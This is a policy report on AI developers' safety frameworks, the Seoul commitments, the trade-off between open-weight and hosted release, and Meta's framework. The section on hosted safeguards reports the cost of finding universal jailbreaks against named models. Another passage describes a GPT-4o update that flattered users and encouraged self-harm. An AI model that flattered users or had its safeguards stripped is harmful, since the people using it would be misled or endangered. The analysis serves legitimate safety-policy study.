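# Open-weight release and late or missing AI safety frameworks

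## Safety frameworks, open weights and the companies that published late

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how dangerous its models may become before it takes further action, and what it will do then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other developers had published their own by December 2025. The frameworks mostly cover severe harms, such as help with making biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

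In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish an AI safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February, and four more later joined them. At the end of 2025, eight of the twenty were still missing from the best-known list of published frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, had never made the promise. Several of these companies release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Meta also released weights, but it did publish a framework.

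### What a safety framework contains

The idea of safety frameworks came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks and identifies the capability threshold as their central part. This is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers further action by the developer. The developer runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the developer must add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or banning their accounts. Most frameworks also include a promise to halt a model's release, or even its development, if the safeguards are not good enough.

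OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in the field as a novice.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model. Its staff first test the model on biology. They might ask specialists to write questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or give novices access to the model and measure how much it helps them. They also have to draw out the model's full ability, because a weaker test would understate the danger. If the results put the model at High, OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

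OpenAI sets a higher threshold, "Critical", for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could fully engineer or synthesize a biological threat without human help if connected to laboratory tools. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The decision therefore depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for the developer's safeguards. A very capable model with strong safeguards may pass even when a weaker one with no safeguards against misuse fails.

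By METR's count, only nine of the twelve published frameworks contain capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework focuses more on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophes. Under a strict definition that requires thresholds and a stated response to them, there were nine safety frameworks at the end of 2025. The record below uses METR's broader count, which is the usual one.

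A company can also publish a framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Whether a company has a framework is therefore a rough measure of how it handles severe risks, but one that outsiders can check.

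### Open weights and hosted access

In practice, a trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can use the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The press often calls such models "open-source", although the developer may keep the training data and the code private.

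With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or by a cloud company under contract. Users reach the model through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests to it. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can log what people ask, block answers, close accounts, or quickly change the safeguards for everyone.

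Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can strip out its safety controls, train it further for their own tasks and run it without a commercial provider. The US standards agency NIST (2026) tested the same model and found that it might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. However, NIST added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

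Hosted access also lets a developer withdraw a model after release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. Anthropic could comply because the model ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, it could have taken down its own download page, but copies that others had already downloaded would have kept working.

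Many companies release a model's weights for free and also sell access to the model on their own servers, largely for commercial reasons. Free weights spread a model quickly. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* credits open release with speeding the worldwide adoption of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen series. Selling access brings in money, which downloads alone do not, and it suits most customers, who don't want to buy and run the hardware that a large model needs.

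In an internal memo, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), defended open release on principle, writing that real security comes from broad participation and oversight, not from technological barriers. But Zhipu's business centers on its hosted platform, according to The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say about the 2 Chinese AI start-ups* (2026). Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan (about 105 million US dollars) in 2025, more than double the year before. MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, took in 79 million dollars from a similar service for businesses and from two consumer apps.

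A company that uses both channels can also release a model through them at different times. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Other developers publish the weights of smaller models and keep their most capable released model on their own servers. "Open" and "closed" are therefore more accurate as descriptions of a particular release than of a company.

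### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit they were hosting in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government stressed in its press release that the group included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary, and the text includes no penalty for breaking them.

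The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris in February 2025. That gave them about nine months. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, also records what the companies undertook to do in substance:

- to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training;
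- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them;
- to describe how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and to develop or deploy a model further only if they judge that the residual risk stays below them;
- in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

The promises to set thresholds, assess residual risk and hold back a model that is too dangerous apply to every signatory, including companies that release weights. The text does not mention open-weight or open-source models. It comes closest where signatories promise to protect "unreleased model weights" against theft. The word "unreleased" shows that the drafters expected some companies to release weights, and the promise does not require them to protect weights they have already released.

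One passage may even be more demanding for open-weight models than for closed ones. Signatories are to consider the context in which they deploy a model and how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, and they can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards once the weights are public.

The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A small developer could argue that its models are not capable enough to count, whether it releases weights or sells only hosted access. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the named companies promised to publish a framework, and a framework can simply record that no model has come near a threshold.

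Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its list: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit was due the following week (MLex, 2025), so it would be unfair to judge these four by that deadline. But Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, had been on the list since May 2024.

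Until then, Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the absence of the others did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest, since the creators of the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. A table by the Future of Life Institute still lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as "Not Signed", so they have not broken a Seoul commitment by not publishing a framework.

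### Who published, and when

The fullest public record is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that METR first posted on 8 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. An early version shows eleven companies with a framework and seven without: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR placed two more signatories in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, without a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, the models that run on phones and other appliances, but METR left it off its main list of company policies.

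NVIDIA is the only company that later moved to the group with a framework. METR's list after that change still has six companies without one, and its entries for IBM and Samsung are the same as before. METR's December 2025 comparison again lists twelve companies with published frameworks. There is less evidence for 2026, because the Future of Life Institute follows only nine companies and stopped collecting it on 3 June. The table gives the latest date covered by each signatory's record.

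| Company | Signed | Status in early 2025 | Latest status on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Published, first version September 2023 | Updated (2026) |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Published | Published, without capability thresholds (December 2025) |
| G42 | May 2024 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| Google | May 2024 | Published | Updated (June 2026) |
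| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing practice | No framework for severe risks (December 2025) |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | None (December 2025) |
| Meta | May 2024 | Published | Updated (June 2026) |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | None (December 2025); reviewers still asking for one in July 2026 |
| Naver | May 2024 | Published | Published, without capability thresholds (December 2025) |
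| OpenAI | May 2024 | Published | Updated (June 2026) |
| Samsung | May 2024 | On-device framework only | On-device framework only (December 2025) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | None (December 2025) |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft | Updated (June 2026) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | None (June 2026) |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | None (December 2025) |
| Magic | February 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
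| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | None (December 2025) |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | None | Published, without capability thresholds (December 2025) |

An earlier table by the Future of Life Institute lists Zhipu's safety framework as published and partly in force, but METR never listed one. The institute's July 2026 index states that the company "has no published framework" and recommends that it write one. This report's table follows the index because it is more recent and agrees with METR's list. The index makes the same finding about Alibaba and DeepSeek.

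A safety framework published in 2024 shows what a company chose to do, but one published in 2026 may only reflect the rules where the company does business. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it, and the European Union has issued a code of practice that covers similar ground. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

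Several companies with late or missing safety frameworks built their names on open-weight models, including Mistral and Zhipu, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba outside the Seoul group. Open release could plausibly contribute to these gaps, because a published threshold may be a greater burden for a developer that cannot monitor or recall what it has released. But these companies also differ from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in size, home country, the laws they face and how close their models come to the frontier. Any of these differences could delay a framework on its own, so the pattern does not establish whether open release is a cause.

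## Why a published threshold may cost an open-weight developer more

If open release does delay safety frameworks, the reason may be that a published threshold restricts open-weight developers more. A company that sells hosted access can usually add safeguards to a dangerous model and then release it, but if the company publishes weights, its own framework may rule out the release.

The full argument has six steps:

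1. A company that publishes a safety framework promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and to hold the model back if the safeguards are too weak.
2. The company can enforce and update safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on weights that other people have downloaded.
3. Crossing a threshold therefore means "add safeguards" for a hosted model, and often "do not release" for an open-weight one.
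4. Developers can foresee this before they write a framework.
5. A published framework binds them, because outsiders can compare what they do with what they promised.
6. Open-weight developers therefore have a reason to publish late or not at all.

### From a threshold to a release decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds use what a model can do as a proxy for risk. They do not measure how likely or severe the harm would be. Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release, because that decision depends on the residual risk.

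According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some frameworks commit developers to deleting a model's weights if safeguards fall short, while others commit them only to pausing development. Both commitments are useful before an open release, but afterwards the developer can delete only its own copy of the weights.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

A company that hosts its model can monitor and filter its use, check and limit its customers, repair safeguards, and withdraw the model or return to an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options when they release a model's weights. Toh and Jain (2026) are more precise in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, saying that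 the developer loses control over each downloaded copy. A developer that also hosts the model keeps the controls on its own servers, but anyone can avoid them by using a downloaded copy.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

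A developer can publish filters together with the weights, but users can switch them off. In joint guidance for businesses, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Customers who run the model may have to supply the missing controls themselves.

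In practice, some control over how a model is used can remain after its weights are released. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could work with these companies to monitor use. The largest models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff, which limits who can run or modify them. But a single capable group can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

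That leaves the safeguards inside the model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. People who hold the weights can weaken or remove this training too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, concludes that an open-weight model's residual risk depends on safeguard durability. Durability is the share of a safeguard's effect that survives once others can modify the weights. Because nobody can measure durability well, estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

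### A worked example

Suppose two companies have each built a model with a risk of 10 on some scale before safeguards. Each company's framework tolerates a residual risk of 3, and both companies have safeguards that remove 80% of the risk. These numbers are invented, and no real framework measures risk this neatly.

One company hosts its model, so its safeguards keep their full effect. The residual risk is 20% of 10, or 2, which is below the tolerance of 3, so the release proceeds.

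The other company wants to publish its weights. Suppose its safeguards have a durability of 25%, meaning a quarter of their effect survives. They then remove 20% of the risk instead of 80%, which leaves a residual risk of 8. If the company follows its framework, it keeps the weights private.

As a formula:

residual risk = raw risk × (1 − effectiveness × durability)

The hosted model's durability is 100%, and the open-weight model would need a durability of at least 87.5% to pass. The table applies the same safeguards to both less dangerous and more dangerous models.

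| Raw risk | Residual risk if hosted | Residual risk if open-weight | What the framework allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Hosting or open release |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | Hosting only |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | Neither |

Release mode matters only for models between harmless and extremely dangerous, which in this example means a raw risk above 3.75 and up to 15. An open-weight developer reaches the limit of its framework with a model a quarter as dangerous as the one that takes a closed-weight developer to its limit, which is why Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open weights.

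Testing is also more expensive for a company that publishes weights. It needs to know what a skilled team could modify the model to do, and may have to train a copy towards misuse to find out. A company that hosts its model can test the product as customers will use it, with every safeguard in place.

### How much a company stands to lose

If a framework prevents a company from publishing a model's weights, the company can still host the model. It therefore loses only the extra value an open release would have had over hosting alone, which may be much less than the value of the model.

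Suppose an open release would be worth 100 to a company, counting the attention it attracts and the customers who later pay for hosted access. Keeping the weights private costs the company 20 if it could earn 80 from hosting alone, but 90 if it has hardly any hosted business and could earn only 10. The argument is therefore strongest for companies that rely on grants, investment or consulting and use free weights to become known. It is weaker for a company like Zhipu, which already earns most of its money from hosted services.

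The loss may also be temporary, since a company that publishes its weights a month later loses a month's advantage. Tse and colleagues recommend several alternatives for models of intermediate risk, such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that such a staged release lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards before publishing the weights.

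A company has to decide whether to publish a framework before it knows whether the framework will ever stop a release. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that its next model will cross a threshold and, if that happens, a 50% chance that the framework will stop a release the company would otherwise have made. The expected loss is then 10% of the full loss, or 2 for the company with a strong hosted business and 9 for the one without. If publishing brings benefits worth 5, it is worthwhile only for the company with the hosted business.

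The 50% matters because many companies would hold back a dangerous model even without a framework. Writing the policy down is a significant burden only for a company that expects to be tempted to release such a model.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights, so one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore lose users to a less careful rival without preventing much harm.

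### What a company gains by publishing

Publishing a framework also has benefits, some of which may be larger for open-weight developers. A business that runs a model on its own servers needs to know which risks the developer has dealt with and which it must handle itself. Kapoor and colleagues found the division of responsibility between developers and users of open models unclear, and urged developers to say which safety practices they apply and which they leave to others. A framework is a natural place to give this information.

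Governments could make a minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public contracts, as the nonprofit FAR.AI proposes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A company that publishes its safety practices would find it easier to meet such a condition. Where the law requires a framework, as California's does for large frontier developers, publishing one also avoids penalties.

Reputation should matter most for companies that signed the Seoul commitments, since anyone can see that they have missed the deadline. It probably matters less to the many people who download free weights. They sign no contract with the developer and can choose a model for its performance and price without reading a safety document.

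### Hosted safeguards fail too

The worked example assumes that hosted safeguards remove 80% of the risk. Some remove much less. FAR.AI tested four leading hosted models to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable methods of bypassing a model's safeguards that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

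FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Finding an attack on Grok that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, so an expert might succeed for less.

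If a hosted company's safeguards removed only half the risk in the example, its residual risk would be 5, and its framework would also forbid the release. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming closed models are inherently safer. A company with weak safeguards may have as much reason to avoid firm thresholds as one that publishes weights.

But a hosted company can repair the damage. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence, which other developers already use. A hosted company can therefore publish a threshold and expect to meet it through more engineering.

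Open-weight models may also start with weaker safeguards, in which case it matters less whether others can remove them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Open release may explain GLM-5.2's lack of refusals, because a developer has less reason to build safeguards that others can remove. Equally, its developer may have given safety a low priority for other reasons.

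### Could safeguards last after release?

If safeguards survived modification, a threshold would burden an open-weight developer little more than a closed one. Researchers have tried two main ways to achieve this. One is to train the finished model so that its safeguards resist removal. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Training models to resist hostile retraining has worked poorly so far. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of such methods often claim their models can resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining. In other researchers' tests, even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps. The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can build in enough resistance to be a serious obstacle,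 since even long retraining runs can be quick and cheap.

Filtering the training data works better, at least in biology. In several experiments, it was far harder to teach hazardous biological material to models trained without it than to models that developers had tried to fix after training. According to Tse and colleagues, filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the model's training compute, although it also removed many harmless documents.

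If filtering lowered the raw risk in the worked example from 10 to 3.5, the same weak safeguards would leave a residual risk of 2.8, and the company could publish its weights. Durable filtering could therefore remove most of the extra burden a biological threshold places on an open-weight developer.

Filtering training data would not work against every threat. A model trained without material on a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if a user supplies the right textbook or paper. Filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for general behaviour such as refusing requests, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter strict enough to stop attacks might ruin the model for legitimate work.

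An open-weight developer has to filter its training data before it trains the model, but it may discover only at the end of training that the filter failed. It would then have to start again or keep the weights private. A company that hosts its model could add new filters around it within days.

### Developers behind the frontier

A threshold places no burden on a developer until one of its models reaches it. Most open-weight developers are behind the leading closed companies, so they might expect another developer to cross each threshold first.

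From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed models on an index that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds from many capability tests. Its previous estimate was three months. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up if its score is not significantly worse than the closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months. The true gap could be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

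AISI put the gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. On short tasks that test individual skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

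Later evidence does not show the gap closing further. The Decoder reported in August that AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six- to seven-month gap in cyber, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their estimates may not be a trend.

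With a gap of this size, the wording of a company's threshold determines whether publishing it is a small burden. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A follower would cross a threshold like that only a few months after the leader, and would then face the full burden. If the threshold instead depends on what a model adds to those already available, the follower might never cross it.

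### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed it in February 2024 as a way to settle arguments about open models. They had noticed that some researchers called a model dangerous for giving out information that anyone could find with a web search. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
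2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left their risk analysis incomplete. They also analysed two threats themselves, and judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software weaknesses, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. The judgement about software weaknesses dates from early 2024, when models were far less capable.

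How much risk a release adds depends heavily on which model it is compared with. The open-weight model in the worked example has a residual risk of 8. If a similar open-weight model with a risk of 7.5 is already available, the new release adds 0.5. Compared with a well-protected hosted model with a risk of 2, it adds 6. A developer that wants to release its weights has an obvious reason to choose the first comparison.

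Many developers now use marginal risk, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that they measure it against different baselines, including human performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework that reserves its "critical" threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a given attack. If another company's model already made that attack possible, a new model might not meet the threshold, however dangerous it was. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, with the most for a model that surpasses the best closed models and much less for one well below them.

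The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose every company may release a model only if it adds no more than 1 to the existing risk. Ten releases that each add 0.9 would all pass but together raise the risk by 9, three times the total that the frameworks in the worked example allow. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as each release.

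Kapoor and colleagues did not intend marginal risk alone to settle release decisions. Their method doesn't weigh the risk of an open release against its benefits, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Still, a company behind the frontier could publish a framework with a relative threshold and get most of the benefits of having one while changing almost nothing about its releases. This weakens the argument that a published threshold burdens open-weight developers more.

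### How firmly a framework binds

The cost argument also assumes that companies expect to keep their promises. That is doubtful, because outsiders can hardly check vague commitments and companies can rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient.

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares their earlier and later wording. One developer originally promised not to release a model externally if it reached a "high" risk threshold. Its later text allows deployment once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. xAI's framework had set a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK. The later version replaces this limit with a general criterion for accepting risk.

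If a company can rewrite its framework this easily, publishing one constrains it little, so fear of being bound is a poor explanation for silence. It is a better explanation for a company that takes its promises seriously, or that expects journalists, customers or courts to do so. As more laws require companies to follow their own frameworks, the commitment becomes riskier to break, but the same laws make it harder to publish nothing.

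Vague wording helps companies that host their models more than it helps open-weight developers. A promise to deploy only with "sufficient" safeguards lets a hosting company keep adding safeguards until it is satisfied. An open-weight developer could make the same promise, but anyone could download the model and show that its safeguards were easy to remove.

### What the argument predicts

If the cost argument is right, four things should be true of the companies' behaviour.

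If a published threshold is a greater burden for open-weight companies, they should take longer to publish a framework than hosted companies of similar size, in similar countries and with similarly capable models. Without those comparisons, a delay is weak evidence. It could also occur because frameworks suit the business of companies that sell hosted access, or because smaller companies have fewer staff to write them.

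If a published threshold burdens open-weight developers more, a company that releases some models openly and hosts others should accept firmer commitments for the hosted ones. Comparing models within one company is a better test than comparing companies, because the company's size, home country and leaders stay roughly the same.

If open release is what keeps a company from publishing a framework, the company should publish one after it stops releasing the weights of its flagship (its most capable released model), because a threshold no longer puts its most important release at risk. If it hosts its flagship for a year or more and still publishes nothing, open release was probably not the reason.

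A further prediction is that open-weight companies that do publish should choose thresholds that are harder to cross, either by setting them higher than hosted companies do or by defining them relative to other models. Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open weights, so a company that adopted them would be evidence against this prediction. A relative threshold is more ambiguous evidence, because a developer might choose it to protect its releases or because it sincerely believes that marginal risk is the right measure.

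## Meta: one company under open and closed release

Meta wrote its first safety framework while it was publishing the weights of its best models. It replaced that framework in April 2026, on the day it launched a new flagship model without releasing its weights. The two periods allow a comparison within one company, but between them Meta also reorganised its AI labs, built a far stronger model and faced new laws on safety frameworks.

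### A framework on the deadline

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit. Few companies had invested more in open release. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* reports that in March Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Llama, the company's family of open-weight models, had reached a billion downloads. Meta's timing suggests that the burden of a published threshold is not enough to keep open-weight developers from publishing frameworks on time.

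Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, a post that accompanied the framework, says the company was keeping the promise it made in Seoul. Most of the post defends openness. Meta argued that free access to expensive technology lets more people compete and invent, and that open-sourcing AI "is not optional" if the United States is to keep its lead. It also claimed that openness improves safety, because outside researchers can test an open model independently and help the company anticipate risks.

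Meta states in the framework that it intends to keep releasing models openly, so it presented its thresholds as compatible with open release from the start. Whether they were compatible depends on how hard they were to cross.

### From catastrophe to threshold

Many developers start from an ability, such as skill in biology, and decide how much of it is too much. Meta started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards:

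1. Name a catastrophic outcome.
2. Describe a threat scenario, meaning a way in which someone could use a model to bring the outcome about.
3. List the abilities a model would need for that scenario.
4. Test the model for those abilities and, if it has them all to a sufficient degree, test whether it would make the scenario possible.

Meta chose six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is the spread of known weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. In a scenario for this outcome, a small group gains the scientific and practical ability to do complex laboratory work. The model abilities to test for include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts.

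Meta listed an outcome only if it met four conditions. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible route to it, the harm had to be devastating, and the effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources.

Meta then sorted models into three risk levels. A *moderate* model gave no significant help towards any threat scenario, and Meta could release it. A *high* model gave significant help but did not make a whole scenario possible. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a core research team while it tried to reduce the risk to moderate. A *critical* model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards could not prevent this under the planned form of release. Meta promised to stop developing any such model.

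Under its promise to stop, Meta would pause if a model seemed to reach the critical level and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would write a new scenario that included that barrier and rate the model again, possibly as high rather than critical. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model that can complete one difficult step of an attack may not be able to complete the whole attack. But it also let Meta revise a test after a model had failed it, when the company would have most reason to want a different result.

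Meta set no numerical limits. It considered the science of evaluation too weak to determine how much help was "significant", so senior managers would decide with advice from experts. An outsider could not have predicted a model's rating from the framework's text.

### Could an open-weight company live with "uniquely enable"?

Meta defined a model as uniquely enabling a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A company a few months behind the leaders might never reach this threshold, as with other relative thresholds.

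However, this test governed development. Meta ruled out open release already at the high level, where the test was "significant uplift", or significantly better performance on the tasks an attacker needs. That test was also relative, though it looks much stricter, because Meta's definition of uplift studies let the comparison group use textbooks, the internet and *existing AI models*.

Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time without AI, 30% with the best model already available and 33% with Meta's new model (these numbers are invented). The new model raises the success rate by 28 percentage points compared with no AI, but by only 3 compared with the best existing model. If Meta used the second comparison, it could reasonably call the new model's risk moderate and publish the weights.

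The cyber thresholds were also hard to cross. In the first scenario, a model had to break into a fully patched corporate network, protected by the best security practices, with no human help and for much less than criminals charge for the same service. Many real networks are easier targets, and a model that could attack only those would not meet the description, although it could do great damage.

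The line between high and critical is also unclear. A model might greatly improve an attacker's performance on every important task, yet Meta might judge that it did not enable the whole scenario. To decide whether the attack "would not occur" without the model, Meta would need to know what the attackers would otherwise have done. Both levels ruled out an open release, but the distinction determined whether Meta could keep training the model.

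Most of the safeguards Meta gave as examples were unsuited to open weights. They were extra training, misuse filtering, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking by country, and staged release. Only the extra training stays with a downloaded copy. Meta listed better ways to monitor open models after release as a subject for future research.

For models below the critical level, Meta would also weigh risks against benefits, including the value of wide access for science and business. It treated openness as a benefit because publishing weights shows outsiders how a model works and lets them check the company's claims. This is an advantage over hosted access, where outsiders can usually test only what the company allows. But most outside researchers get the weights only when everyone else does, so their findings come too late to stop the release.

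So Meta accepted in writing that it could not release a dangerous model with open weights. It also chose thresholds that it was unlikely to reach soon, and noted that the listed catastrophes were beyond its current models. This fits the cost argument, which is that an open-weight developer that publishes a framework will choose thresholds that are hard to cross or relative to other models. OpenAI, by contrast, compares its models with the tools of 2021. Meta gave a different reason for its choice, though it would lead to the same text. It wanted to judge a model by the harm it makes possible and avoid exaggerating the risk because of a single ability.

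### Llama 4

Two months after publishing the framework, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. Under the framework, Meta could publish a frontier model's weights only if it rated the model's risk as moderate.

The framework did not commit Meta to publishing such ratings, only to sharing relevant information through research papers and model cards, the short documents that accompany a model. It may not have applied to Llama 4 at all. The introduction covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the definitions at the end cover only those that exceed them. If a developer has fallen behind, its new models could meet neither criterion and so fall outside the framework.

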